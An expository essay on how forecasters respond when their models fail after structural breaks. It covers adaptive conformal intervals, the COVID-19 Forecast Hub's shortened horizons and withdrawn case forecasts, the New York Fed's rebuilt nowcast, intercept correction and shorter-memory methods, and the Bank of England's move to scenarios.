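An alarm helps the users of a forecast only when the forecaster changes what it publishes. The mildest change is to widen the prediction intervals. A forecaster can also shorten the horizon, attach a written caution, or stop publishing. These steps range roughly from a less precise forecast to none at all, and the US COVID-19 case forecasts went through most of them in the second half of 2021.

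### Intervals that widen after a miss

The simplest way to put an interval around a forecast is to use past errors. With 100 of them, a forecaster can take the 95th smallest, ignoring signs, and extend the interval that far on either side of the new forecast. This is the basic idea of conformal prediction. The intervals contain the actual outcome about 95% of the time as long as new errors resemble old ones, which stops being true when the regime changes.

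Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, made the interval respond to its own record. Their method keeps a permitted miss rate $a$ and updates it after each outcome:

$$a \leftarrow a + g \times (\text{target} - \text{miss}).$$

Here "miss" is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 if it fell inside, and $g$ is a step size. The next interval aims for coverage of $1 - a$. A miss lowers $a$ and widens the next interval, and a hit raises $a$ slightly. The method works with any forecasting model because it needs only the past errors and the record of hits and misses.

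With a target of 0.05 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers $a$ by 0.0475 and each hit raises it by 0.0025. Two misses in a row have a drastic effect:

| Event | Permitted miss rate $a$ | Next interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | 95% |
| First miss | 0.0025 | 99.75% |
| Second miss | −0.045 | Unbounded |
| 18 hits | 0 | As wide as the largest past error |
| 20 more hits | 0.05 | 95% |

A miss rate can't be below zero, so when $a$ is negative the interval has no limits. If the forecasts are weekly, users get 18 weeks of intervals that include every possible value. This amounts to withdrawing the forecast without telling users, yet each week still counts as a hit because an interval without limits always contains the outcome.

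### What the guarantee promises

The whole cycle in the table contains 2 misses and 38 hits, a miss rate of exactly 5%. This is how the method keeps its long-run promise. Whenever $a$ is back at its starting value, misses have made up exactly the target share. Since $a$ can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1, Gibbs and Candès can prove that after $T$ forecasts the average miss rate is within

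$$\frac{\max(a_1, 1 - a_1) + g}{gT}$$

of the target, where $a_1$ is the starting value. In the example this is $20/T$, or 20 percentage points after 100 forecasts and 2 points after 1,000. The proof assumes nothing about the data, so it holds through any number of breaks.

Most of that margin allows for too few misses. Because $a$ can't fall below $-g$, the number of misses can exceed the number implied by the target share by at most $(a_1 + g)/g$, which is two in the example. The method stays within this limit during a break by making the interval unbounded, so the limit offers less protection than it suggests.

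A smaller step avoids this but gives up the protection. Gibbs and Candès used 0.005 in their experiments, so each miss lowers $a$ by only 0.00475, and $a$ stays positive through ten misses in a row. As long as $a$ isn't negative, the interval reaches no further than the largest past error. In a growing epidemic each error can be larger than all earlier ones, so ten weekly forecasts in a row could miss, leaving a hospital that needed them with no coverage during those weeks. The guarantee would still hold, because 190 hits over the next three and a half years would bring the average miss rate back to 5%.

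A better algorithm could not remove this flaw. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, point out that a forecaster who makes no assumptions about the data can guarantee coverage at a given moment only with infinitely wide intervals.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with a target coverage of 90%. They show results for four stocks on which ordinary intervals clearly failed, including the mortgage company Fannie Mae in the 2008 crisis. The adaptive intervals stayed close to the target on these four. But coverage was averaged over 500 trading days at a time, so if every interval had missed for a whole month of the crisis, the average would have fallen only from 90% to about 86%.

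### False alarms in the width

Intervals that respond quickly to change also respond to chance misses. If nothing has changed and the interval misses exactly as often as $a$ allows, then with a step of 0.05, about one miss in three would be followed by another soon enough to make the interval unbounded.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that some of this instability is unavoidable. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who issues 400 intervals at 95% expects 20 misses, and chance typically moves that number by about 4.4 in either direction. The method in the example never allows more than two misses above the target share, so it has to widen and narrow intervals that were already right. Gui and colleagues show that these unnecessary adjustments become negligible if the permitted deviation in the count grows at least as fast as the square root of the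 number of forecasts. After 400 forecasts, such a limit might allow 20 misses too many, which keeps the intervals steadier in quiet times but allows a long run of misses at a break.

Users can't tell from a wider interval alone whether the forecaster has found a structural break or was just unlucky last week, so the forecaster should tell them why the interval widened.

### Correcting the width directly

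Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid unbounded intervals by adjusting the half-width $w$ itself:

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \times (\text{miss} - \text{target}).$$

The step $\eta$ is usually set to a tenth of the largest recent error. Suppose the half-width is 20 and a break makes every error 50. Then $\eta$ is 5 and each miss adds 4.75 to the half-width, which reaches 48.5 after six misses and 53.3 after seven. Seven intervals in a row therefore miss the outcome before one covers it.

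Longer horizons add to the number of misses. Wang and Hyndman (2024), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, stress that a forecaster learns the error of a four-week-ahead forecast only after four weeks, and by then has issued three more. In the example, this delay raises the number of misses from seven to ten. Wang and Hyndman's long-run guarantee for a horizon of $h$ periods includes an extra term of $h$ divided by the number of forecasts, and they warn that the guarantee doesn't prevent low coverage over shorter stretches.

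They saw such a stretch when forecasting daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria up to seven days ahead. In many 100-day windows after September 2014, the intervals from a multi-day version of adaptive conformal inference contained actual demand less often than the 90% target. Methods that also adjusted for the running total of past misses largely avoided this, but their intervals were wider.

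A forecaster can react sooner by predicting its own errors. Angelopoulos and colleagues added a second model to do this and tested it on the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's four-week-ahead forecasts of deaths in California. Over ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the Hub's 80% intervals missed the actual number of deaths eight times, while the corrected intervals missed it three times. The second model had learned from errors in all 50 states, most of which were going through the wave at about the same time.

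This is encouraging, but it comes from a later reconstruction whose settings the team chose by rule of thumb, and coverage of 70% was still below the target. The correction also depends on data from other places. A central bank forecasting one country's inflation has fewer parallel series, and after 2021 other countries' forecasts failed at the same time as its own.

Some newer methods adapt faster by using more information about the past. *Conformal Prediction for Time-series Forecasting with Change Points* (2025) describes one that keeps a separate permitted miss rate for each regime and combines the intervals when the regime seems to be switching. The method learns to recognise regimes from its training data, so it should help most when a known regime returns, as when a calm market turns volatile again, and less when the regime is new.

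### The Forecast Hub shortens its horizon

The Hub had no automatic correction of this kind in 2021. Its combined forecast, or ensemble, took the median of all teams' forecasts at each percentile. The top of its 95% interval was therefore the median of the teams' upper limits, so if most teams were overconfident, the ensemble was too.

From July 2020, the ensemble predicted cases up to four weeks ahead, a horizon the Hub had chosen partly from experience with influenza. Lopez and colleagues report that in November 2020, even the one-week-ahead 95% intervals contained the observed case counts in fewer than half of the states and territories.

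The Hub acted ten months later, when the Delta wave was already close to its peak. On 6 September 2021 it cut the horizon for cases from four weeks to two, and on 27 September to one. It also cut the horizon for hospital admissions from 28 days to 14. In explaining the changes, Reich and colleagues report that, over the whole record, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered 89% to 92% of outcomes one week ahead for cases, hospital admissions and deaths. At three and four weeks, coverage for cases was below 80%.

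Reich and colleagues say they had no criteria in advance. After looking at the plots, they settled on an informal rule that a forecast is reliable enough to publish if the coverage of its 95% intervals never stays below 50% for more than three consecutive weeks. Nearly all the forecasts they suspended had broken this rule. They also checked accuracy relative to the Hub's baseline.

Because the rule was chosen after seeing the results, those results can't show whether it picks out forecasts that will fail in future. A slightly different threshold would have changed which forecasts passed. The next wave provided a test on new data. One-week-ahead case forecasts had passed in September, but in December, as Omicron spread, reported cases fell outside the 95% interval in most places at every horizon, including one week.

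The rule would also have been slow as a live alarm. It triggers only after four bad weeks in a row, and a four-week-ahead forecast can't be checked for four weeks, so the alarm can't come until seven weeks after the first bad forecast is made. A CUSUM of the errors would usually be faster.

Still, the rule had one advantage over a new judgement each week, because anyone could check it. The Hub also made it harder to restore long-range forecasts than to withdraw them. Such forecasts can look accurate for months and then fail, so Reich and colleagues wanted to see good forecasts through both the rise and the fall of another wave first.

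### Why death forecasts stayed

Forecasts of deaths met the rule at every horizon. Their 95% intervals still covered 88% of outcomes four weeks ahead, and their advantage over the baseline grew from 33% at one week to 47% at four weeks.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases by several weeks, so forecasters can use this month's reported infections to predict next month's deaths. They have no comparably reliable early signal for cases. Lopez and colleagues point out that forecasts of French hospital admissions also did well, and that the French models, like the American death models, generally used local case reports.

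Choosing what to forecast is therefore part of responding to a break. A surge in infections causes large errors in a model of cases, but a model of deaths can use the rise in cases to predict the deaths that follow. However, a warning about deaths arrives after most of the chances to prevent the infections have passed, and it depends on a stable link between cases and deaths.

### Cautions, then withdrawal

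The CDC decided separately what to show the public. After the Hub cut its horizon, the CDC could still publish case forecasts one to four weeks ahead in some weeks but only one week ahead in others, under criteria that changed over time. It also attached a strong disclaimer.

The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021, according to Lopez and colleagues. The CDC's archived page *COVID-19 Forecasting and Mathematical Modeling* (2023) gives the date as February 2022. A U.S. Department of Health & Human Services notice supports the earlier date, because it already said on 26 January 2022 that the CDC would keep collecting case forecasts but wouldn't summarise them until their performance had improved for a sustained period.

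Lopez and colleagues evaluated about 9.7 million case forecasts from the period up to the withdrawal, most of them for individual counties. Nearly every team was overconfident. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any geographic level. Only one team, with its model LNQ-ens1, had 95% intervals that covered at least 90% of outcomes at the national, state and county levels, and it had stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave. Other teams' 95% intervals covered as little as 23% of outcomes.

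The teams also misjudged turning points. Forecasts of rising cases were most common in weeks when cases were peaking, and forecasts of falling cases often continued after cases had reached their low point. The last ensemble the CDC posted, in December 2021, had the worst weighted interval scores of the period.

Case forecasts never improved enough to be brought back. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub stopped producing its ensemble forecasts for cases in February 2023, for deaths in March 2023 and for hospital admissions in May 2024.

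The January 2022 notice warned readers not to use the forecasts to decide whether or when a trend might change rapidly, which is much better than general advice to be careful because it names the decision to avoid. But the U.S. Department of Health & Human Services used the same sentence in March 2023 on its page for death forecasts, which had a far better record. When a caution stays the same for over a year, on good forecasts and bad ones, readers can't use it to judge whether this week's forecast is worse than usual.

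### The New York Fed rebuilds its nowcast

The Federal Reserve Bank of New York also withdrew a forecast, the Staff Nowcast, in September 2021, but later repaired the model and brought it back. The Nowcast was an automated weekly estimate of US economic growth in the current quarter, which the bank had published since April 2016. The model condensed dozens of monthly series, such as employment, retail sales and business surveys, into a few common factors. The estimate was revised whenever a new figure differed from the model's prediction.

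In the pandemic, those differences were far larger than anything in the data the model had learned from. The New York Fed (2023) attributed the suspension to uncertainty around the pandemic. *The New York Fed Staff Nowcast 2.0* (Almuzara, Baker and colleagues, 2023) states more specifically that extreme swings in many input series made the model hard to estimate.

The bank relaunched the nowcast on 8 September 2023, with several changes:

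- The amount of noise in each series and factor can now vary over time, so the model can treat a burst of large surprises as a noisier period.
- The model can label a surprise as a one-off, two to five times the normal size, and give it less influence on later estimates.
- An extra "COVID" factor accounts for movements that many series shared between March and September 2020, and is switched off at all other times.
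- The long-run growth rate can drift, which reduces the pull towards an old average.
- Each estimate comes with 50% and 68% probability intervals.

To test the new model, Almuzara and colleagues reconstructed the estimates it would have given each week since 2006. Before the pandemic, its final estimates for each quarter were slightly more accurate than the old model's, with a mean squared error of 1.3 against the first official figures, compared with 1.5. From late 2020 to early 2023, its mean squared error was 7.7, a typical error of 2.8 percentage points. It estimated growth in each of the first two quarters of 2022, but the first official figures showed that the economy had shrunk in both. The comparison with the old model stops in 2019, so it doesn't show how much the redesign helped with the problem that led to the suspension.

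The reconstruction of spring 2020 looks less successful. When the April employment figures arrived, the new model's estimate of second-quarter growth fell to −143.1% at an annual rate, which is impossible because an economy that stopped producing anything would shrink by 100%. The estimate recovered to −36.6% by the end of the quarter, fairly close to the first official figure of −32.9%. In its account of the relaunch, the bank's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, presents the episode as evidence of the model's flexibility.

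The width of the intervals gave users almost no warning, though. The 68% interval was 2.9 points wide at the start of the quarter, grew to about 6.5 points in April, and had shrunk to 2.8 points by the end, when the estimate missed by 3.7 points. In the next quarter, the final 68% interval was 2.7 points wide and the estimate missed by 8.2 points, about six times the distance from the centre of the interval to its edge.

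Even this record benefits from hindsight, because nobody in April 2020 could have known that a special pandemic factor should run until September. The next shock will need its own factor, and someone will have to decide when to switch it on.

The New York Fed was still updating the nowcast in late August 2026, according to its *Applied Macroeconomics & Econometrics Center (AMEC)* page. Resuming the nowcast was easier to justify than resuming COVID-19 case forecasts would have been, because the bank had identified a specific weakness, sensitivity to extreme data, and could change the model to address it. The Hub's directors had tried many ways of reweighting the teams' models without finding a large improvement.

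### Respiratory forecasts since 2024

US agencies have moved to targets that are easier to forecast. According to CDC's *Behind the Model*, the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which the CDC now coordinates itself, collects forecasts of hospital admissions for the current week and the next three. In February 2026 the CDC also began publishing forecasts of COVID-19's share of emergency department visits. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of March 11, 2026* (2026) gives state forecasts for only the current week and the next two.

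These forecasts have been much better calibrated than the case forecasts of 2021. Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, give the coverage of 95% intervals for influenza admissions:

| Season | US ensemble, national | US ensemble, states | Baseline, national |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 80.8% | 81.2% | 63.5% |
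| 2023–24 | 90.7% | 92.1% | 84.9% |
| 2024–25 | 91.7% | 91.4% | 71.4% |

Coverage above 90% is a good result for the 2024–25 season, which had several peaks and rapid changes. But the coverage figures are averages over a season, and Frutos and colleagues scored only weeks with at least six earlier weeks of forecasts. This excludes most of the first weeks of each season, when a sudden rise would be most surprising.

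Some gaps in these forecasts had nothing to do with accuracy. The CDC's influenza project paused submissions in the week of 25 January 2025, while admissions were rising. On 1 May 2024, US hospitals' duty to report admissions lapsed temporarily, so forecasts for later weeks could not be scored reliably. The COVID-19 Hub stopped accepting forecasts on the same day and resumed later.

England's forecasts for the winter of 2024–25 were well calibrated too. The UK Health Security Agency forecast daily hospital admissions up to 14 days ahead and sent the forecasts to ministers, health officials and hospital managers. Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, found that the 90% intervals usually contained close to 90% of the observed values. Coverage dropped in mid-November, when influenza admissions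 rose earlier than expected.

The agency also gave a simpler forecast, the probabilities that admissions would rise by at least 20%, fall by at least 20% or change by less than that over the next two weeks. Coarser forecasts like this are not necessarily a safe fallback when precise numbers fail, because the direction was also hard to predict. The most likely direction was correct 63% of the time for influenza nationally and 56% for COVID-19. For COVID-19 in local areas it was correct 35% of the time, barely better than guessing among three options.

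### Is a bad forecast better than none?

One objection to withdrawing a forecast is that people lose information when they most want it. This objection has some force for COVID-19 cases, because the ensemble beat the baseline on average in every phase of the epidemic, including the rising phase. A county official who lost the ensemble forecast in December 2021 and instead assumed that next week would look like this week was probably using a worse forecast.

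But false precision does harm. Suppose a hospital plans for the top of a 95% interval, expecting demand to exceed it one time in 40. If coverage falls to 50% in a growing wave and all the misses are on the high side, demand exceeds the plan one time in two, 20 times as often as the hospital was told. The official who assumes no change at least knows that this is a crude guess. Average scores against a baseline don't reflect this difference, because they measure how far the forecast was from the outcome, not how much a user trusted it.

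In England, the agency and its users had agreed to pause forecasts over Christmas, because staff were away and hospitals reported less often. In 2024 influenza peaked during the pause, and decision-makers relied on older forecasts. So when forecasts are withdrawn, people may keep using the last one, which is worse than a new one if the situation is changing quickly. A forecaster who stops publishing should therefore give the last forecast an expiry date.

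However, the pause may have done less harm than it seems. Kennedy and colleagues later ran the models for those weeks and found that they forecast poorly around the peak. New forecasts would have been more up to date but not very accurate.

The Hub's decision in September 2021 was a sensible compromise. It withdrew only the horizons that had failed, and it kept storing the longer forecasts publicly so researchers could study them. The argument for complete withdrawal became strong only in December, when even the one-week-ahead intervals missed in most places. By then officials had other indicators, including hospital admissions and estimates of how fast the virus was spreading. Without such alternatives, a bad forecast with its failures clearly marked might have been worth keeping. Some agencies replace a withdrawn forecast with scenarios, which are weaker claims about the future.

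Recalibrated intervals might have delayed the choice. In autumn 2021 Reich and colleagues were only starting to look at correcting the ensemble for its past errors, and they worried that the corrected intervals might be too wide to be useful. That worry is reasonable for a planner who needs to know how many beds to open next week, but weaker for one deciding whether to keep a reserve at all, because an interval from 350,000 to 3 million cases still shows that a very large wave is possible.

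It is much less clear how users respond to these warnings. The American and English evaluations measure forecast accuracy, and none tests whether people who saw a wide interval or a caution planned differently from people who didn't. A manager who sees a very wide interval might prepare for the worst, look only at the central figure, or ignore the forecast. These responses call for different warnings, and coverage statistics are not enough to choose among those warnings.

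Kennedy and colleagues asked users what they needed and found no consensus. Some cared most about exact numbers and others about the general direction, and they worked at national, regional and local levels. The agency set the 20% threshold for a rise or fall after consulting users. A similar consultation could settle what form a warning should take before one is needed.

Until better evidence exists, the easiest improvement is probably to print each forecast's recent record next to it. Readers in 2021 would have learned more from "Of the last 200 outcomes, 96 fell inside this 95% interval" than they did from a standing caution. The record should also cover the conditions that matter to the user, because an interval for electricity demand can have excellent coverage over a whole year and still fail on most of the hottest days. Wang and Hyndman advise electricity planners to check how often,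 and by how much, demand has exceeded the upper limit on high-demand days before using the intervals to set reserves.

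## Forecasting after a break: corrections, short memory and scenarios

Users must still make decisions after a warning, so a forecaster needs something to replace the failing forecast. A model of the new regime would be best, but the data for it don't exist yet. Until they do, the forecaster can correct the old model with its latest error or give old data less weight. If it has no trustworthy prediction, it can still describe what would happen under stated assumptions.

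### Adding the latest error to the next forecast

The quickest repair is intercept correction, which adds the model's latest error to its next forecast. Suppose that since a location shift, each one-step forecast has been too low by $b$ on average, with noise of variance $v$ around that. The latest error is $b$ plus that period's noise. Adding it removes the bias from the next forecast but brings in the old noise, so the new error is the difference between two noise terms. Its mean square is $2v$, compared with $b^2 + v$ without the correction. The correction therefore lowers the mean squared error only when $b^2$ exceeds $v$.

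In the inflation model whose average moved from 2% to 6%, $b$ is 0.8 points. The table gives the mean squared error for two levels of noise. A half correction adds only half of the latest error.

| Forecast | Noise 0.5, after the shift | Noise 0.5, no shift | Noise 1, after the shift | Noise 1, no shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 0.89 | 0.25 | 1.64 | 1.00 |
| Full correction | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
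| Half correction | 0.47 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.25 |

When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, full correction nearly halves the mean squared error after the shift, but doubles it if there was no shift. A forecaster choosing between full correction and none should correct if the probability of a shift is above 39% (0.25/0.64). When the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, full correction increases the error even after a shift.

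The half correction averages the corrected and uncorrected forecasts. After the shift, it is more accurate than either one at both noise levels, and when nothing has changed it adds much less error than full correction. This is the basic argument for combining models with different memories. The errors of a model that adapts at once partly cancel those of a model that hardly adapts.

For longer forecasts, the forecaster has to repeat the correction at every step. With inflation at 6%, the old model forecasts 5.2% for the next quarter, and adding 0.8 gives 6%. Adding 0.8 again in each later quarter keeps the forecast at 6%, while correcting only the first quarter lets it fall back towards 2%. Repeating the correction also compounds the noise in it. If the latest error were 1.3 instead of 0.8, the corrected forecast would approach 8.5%. As the horizon lengthens, the bias the correction removes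 and the noise it adds grow by the same factor, so the condition $b^2 > v$ is the same at every horizon.

Forecasters used such corrections for decades before anyone explained why they worked. Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, recall that some economists in the 1960s called them "con adjustments". Hendry once asked a forecaster at a US Federal Reserve meeting why anyone would adjust the forecasts of a good model. Advising a British parliamentary committee in 1991 changed his mind, and he and Michael Clements later showed why a correction helps after a location shift.

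### Forecasting changes instead of levels

Another way to get rid of the old average is to forecast the change in a series. Subtracting the inflation model's equation for one quarter from its equation for the next removes the average $m$, which leaves

$$\text{forecast} = y_t + r\,(y_t - y_{t-1}).$$

If inflation has just risen from 2.8% to 3.4%, this gives 3.4 + 0.8 × 0.6, or about 3.9%. The outcome would also average about 3.9%, while the old model forecasts 3.1%. One quarter ahead, this forecast is identical to the one from full intercept correction in this model, so it has the same mean squared error. The British growth model shows the benefit after a real shift, since it lost its bias when forecasters rearranged it in this way.

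Data errors distort a differenced forecast more than the old model's forecast. If an error makes the latest inflation figure 2 points too high, the old model's next forecast is 1.6 points too high and the differenced forecast is 3.6 points too high. Once a correct figure arrives, the error disappears from the old model's forecast, but the differenced forecast is 1.6 points too low because the correction enters it as a fall in inflation.

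The simplest forecast of this kind assumes no change, and it did poorly on recent British inflation, always lagging while inflation was climbing. Castle and colleagues cite a comparison by the economist Coroneo for 2019–23, in which the typical error one quarter ahead was 2.3 percentage points for the no-change forecast and 1.7 for an autoregression.

### British inflation after 2021

Castle and colleagues tried to solve this by finding out what kind of break had occurred. They used a monthly British consumer price index that includes homeowners' housing costs, and a model in which prices follow a straight trend. Their forecaster works like this:

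1. When a one-month-ahead error is too large to be chance, treat that month as a one-off and keep the old trend.
2. If the next error is also large and in the same direction, test whether a new trend explains both.
3. If it does, add the new trend to the model and use it until the next large error.

In some cases the new trend was logarithmic, with prices departing from the old trend by $c \times \ln(k+1)$ after $k$ months, so a single forecast error is enough to estimate $c$. In April 2021 prices were 0.7% above the forecast. Dividing by $\ln 2$ gives a $c$ of about 1%, which puts prices 1.1% above the old trend in May and 2.6% above it after a year. The extra monthly rise shrinks from 0.7% to less than 0.1% over that year, so a forecaster who uses this kind of trend is assuming that a surge will fade.

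The procedure found breaks in April 2021, autumn 2021, April 2022 and October 2023. Its best result came after the third break. Once the errors for April and May 2022 had shown the new trend, the model forecast prices up to September 2023 with a typical error of 0.47%, using no data on energy prices or interest rates. This period included the peak in inflation, at over 9% on this index, and the first eight monthly falls.

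However, Castle and colleagues did the exercise after the event. They dated the start of the second break to August 2021 by looking at a graph, and used a straight trend for that break but logarithmic trends for the others. A forecaster at the time might have chosen differently. They also acknowledge that the fall in inflation was partly automatic. Annual inflation compares prices with those a year earlier, so it drops once a large monthly price rise is more than a year old.

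The method also did not predict any of the breaks. Forecasts made in late 2021 were accurate until March 2022 and then missed the next surge. An employer setting pay for the coming year would have needed to know about that surge in advance.

In simulations with a known change of trend, treating the latest observation as a one-off and returning to the old trend gave slightly worse forecasts than making no correction. Fitting a new straight trend to a single error gave the best forecasts when the break was large. When nothing had changed, adding a trend made forecasts only slightly worse. But a single large error could also come from a faulty reading or a one-time jump in prices, so Castle and colleagues usually wait for a second large error.

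### Shorter memories

A forecaster who always estimates the model on recent data doesn't need to diagnose the break. Five observations after a location shift, the average of the last 100 observations has moved 5% of the way to the new level, while the average of the last 20 has moved 25% of the way. But the shorter average is noisier, with five times the variance.

Two gentler methods reduce the weight of older observations gradually. Discounting reduces the weight of each observation by a fixed percentage per period. Averaging over windows makes one forecast from the latest observation alone, another from the latest two, and so on back to the start of the record, then averages them all. If each forecast is a plain average of its window and there are 100 observations, the latest observation gets about 5% of the total weight and the oldest gets 0.01%.

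Eklund and colleagues, whose simulations showed only small gains from monitoring, also tested these methods. The table shows how each method changed the typical error compared with a model estimated on all the data. The shifts are measured in standard deviations of the noise.

| Method | No break | Shift of 0.4 | Shift of 2.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacting to a CUSUM alarm | 0% | 0% | −18% |
| Last 60 observations | +2% | −1% | −21% |
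| Average over all windows | +1% | −2% | −27% |
| Slow discounting (5% per period) | +4% | −2% | −37% |
| Last 20 observations | +9% | +2% | −42% |
| Fast discounting (10–30% per period) | +25% | +16% | −42% |

No method is best in every column. Fast discounting is as good as any after a large shift but by far the worst otherwise. Averaging over windows achieves about two-thirds of the largest improvement and adds almost no error when there is no break, so it suits a forecaster who doesn't know whether one has happened. It also does better than reacting to an alarm in both columns with a shift.

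This seems to conflict with the British results, where reacting to detected breaks worked very well, but the methods and the breaks differed. Eklund and colleagues' forecaster switched to a new model only gradually after an alarm, while Castle and colleagues estimated one extra term from one or two errors. The British breaks were also large. The April 2021 error was more than three times the usual noise, and the April 2022 error was larger still. Reacting quickly makes sense for breaks that stand out within a month or two, and averaging over windows is safer for smaller ones.

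### Preparing for regimes that haven't happened yet

These methods all need the forecasts to fail first. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry (2011), in *Forecasting breaks and forecasting during breaks*, argue that a break can be forecast only if it has a cause that precedes it, and the forecaster has information about that cause in time and a model that can use it. That information may lie outside the usual economic data. In Britain, a 1984 law that allowed banks to pay interest on instant-access accounts changed how much money people wanted to hold, and no model of past prices and incomes could have predicted that change. Castle, Fawcett and Hendry had no clear-cut example of anyone forecasting an economic break this way.

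Two studies from 2026 apply neural networks to this problem. *Deep-π\** (Montes-Galdón, 2026), a European Central Bank working paper, estimates the persistent part of US inflation from 122 economic indicators, including employment, credit and house building. Standard models treat movements in this persistent part, or trend, as random, so they can't connect a rise to its causes. The new model produces two trends, one for persistent inflation now and one for the level that best predicts inflation over the next year.

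Montes-Galdón tested whether the model would have helped at the time by re-estimating it for every month from December 2020 to November 2023, using only data up to that month. In early 2021 professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.0% over the next year, while the model's forward-looking trend was close to 4%. Inflation turned out to be 7.3%. The model's estimate would have given a central bank reason to doubt that inflation would stay low, but the bank would still have greatly underestimated it.

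Over the whole test, the model's forecasts beat a standard trend model and a no-change forecast but were only about as accurate as an autoregression. Professional forecasters predicted the fall in inflation better. In adapting to the 2021 regime, the model had learned that rising inflation follows a tight labour market, so its forecasts went wrong when this relation weakened in 2022.

The early warning also benefits from hindsight, because Montes-Galdón designed the model after the surge. With the full data up to 2025, the forward-looking trend peaks in March 2021, more than a year before inflation did, but nobody could have seen that peak at the time. The cause of the rise is also uncertain. One version of the network attributes it mainly to the recovery in activity and jobs, and the other to the growth of money and credit in 2020.

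Epidemic forecasters can simulate regimes that are missing from their data. In *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026) trained transformers without any COVID-19 data. Some learned from about 2 million examples of other respiratory diseases, some from about 9 million examples of simulated outbreaks, and some from both. The team then used the models, without retraining, to forecast weekly COVID-19 cases in US states one to four weeks ahead.

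All eight combinations of training data and input beat a no-change baseline between July 2020 and December 2021, which most teams had failed to do during the pandemic. Four also beat the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. Those four were all trained on simulated outbreaks, while the models trained only on real diseases did worse than the ensemble. The 95% intervals covered 84% to 88% of outcomes, compared with 80% for the ensemble. Outcomes still fell outside these intervals about three times as often as the intended 5%.

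The simulated outbreaks remained more useful when Osthus and colleagues gave every model the same number of examples, so the amount of training data doesn't explain the result. They also trained a classifier to tell simulated outbreaks from real outbreaks of other diseases. When applied to COVID-19, it labelled more than 90% of the examples as simulated. The simulations covered a wider range of epidemics than the historical record, and COVID-19 looked more like them than like influenza and other familiar diseases.

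Osthus and colleagues point out that the comparison with the ensemble isn't fair. The Hub's teams worked in real time with incomplete data, while the new models received the final figures. Two of the four winning models also needed case counts for each virus variant, which weren't available quickly enough. The simulator, which generates outbreaks with competing variants, dates from after the pandemic, so its designers may have known from COVID-19 how much variants matter.

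Training on simulated data helps a model recognize more regimes, but only ones the simulator's designers can imagine. Osthus and colleagues, for example, expect their models might fail on daily data because none of the simulated outbreaks had the weekly reporting pattern found in real daily counts.

### From one forecast to several scenarios

Sometimes a forecaster can't find a correction it trusts, for example when the outcome depends on how long a war lasts. It can then publish scenarios, which are projections of what would follow if stated assumptions held. In his 2024 review of the Bank of England's forecasting, Bernanke distinguishes these conditional projections from an unconditional forecast, which predicts what will happen.

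Readers took the Bank's central forecast as a prediction, but it assumed that interest rates would follow the path implied by financial markets, even when the rate-setting committee expected something else. Bernanke recommended giving this forecast less prominence and regularly publishing alternative scenarios with it. Some would show the possible effects of different interest rate policies or an energy shock. Others would assume that the committee was wrong about how the economy works. This last kind is the most useful when a structural break is possible. The committee could, for instance, see how its policy would perform if wages now responded more strongly to inflation.

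Bernanke also recommended abolishing the Bank's fan charts, which surrounded the central forecast with shaded bands of probability. He said they had "weak conceptual foundations" and received little public attention. He suggested replacing them with a discussion of the risks and a record of the Bank's past errors. The Bank would need better software first, because years of makeshift fixes had limited the staff's ability to produce scenarios.

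The Bank of England moved gradually at first. In November 2025, the governor's opening remarks at the *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (Bailey, 2025) presented detailed scenarios with illustrative interest rate responses alongside the central projection. The February *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) kept this arrangement and called the central projection a reasonable baseline. It forecast that inflation would fall to 2.0% by the third quarter of 2026. After conflict in the Middle East disrupted energy supplies, the April *Monetary Policy Report* (Bank of England, 2026) dropped the central projection and presented three scenarios, none of them designated as central.

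| Scenario | Energy prices | Knock-on effects on wages and prices | Peak inflation | Inflation after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Follow futures markets; oil peaks at $108 a barrel | None | A little over 3.5% | A little below 2% |
| B | Same peak, slower fall | Modest | A little over 3.5% | Close to 2% |
| C | Oil peaks at $130 and stays high for longer | Strong and lasting | Over 6% | About 2.5% |

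Energy prices kept rising. The November edition of the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) forecast that inflation would reach about 5% by the middle of 2027, between the peaks of scenarios B and C. Readers who prepared for both in April were better placed than those who relied on February's forecast of 2%. But the scenarios were based on almost three more months of news, including the start of the conflict. A wide enough set of scenarios will also contain almost any outcome, so the November forecast falling between two of them doesn't show that the Bank chose them well.

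### The case for keeping a central forecast

Aikman and Barwell (2026) collected reactions to the Bernanke review from academics, market economists and business analysts who follow the Bank. The main themes included fan charts, scenarios and the status of the central forecast. The discussion also covered whether the committee should publish its preferred interest rate path, which went beyond the review's recommendations.

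The Bank's decision to publish no central forecast in April 2026 was mostly well received, according to *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of its rate-setting committee. The Bank had done this only once before in recent memory, in May 2020, when it published a single illustrative scenario for the pandemic. Taylor nevertheless argued that scenarios should complement a central forecast and can't replace it. Households and firms need some idea of the most likely path, and if the Bank doesn't provide one, they will get it from markets and commentators.

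Taylor also argued that a central forecast exists even if nobody publishes it, because the staff build each scenario by changing something in a baseline. An error in the baseline then spreads to every scenario, which is a real danger after a structural break. If a model underestimates how much firms pass on higher costs, as the Bank's did in 2021–22, all its energy scenarios will show too little inflation unless the staff also change that part of the model.

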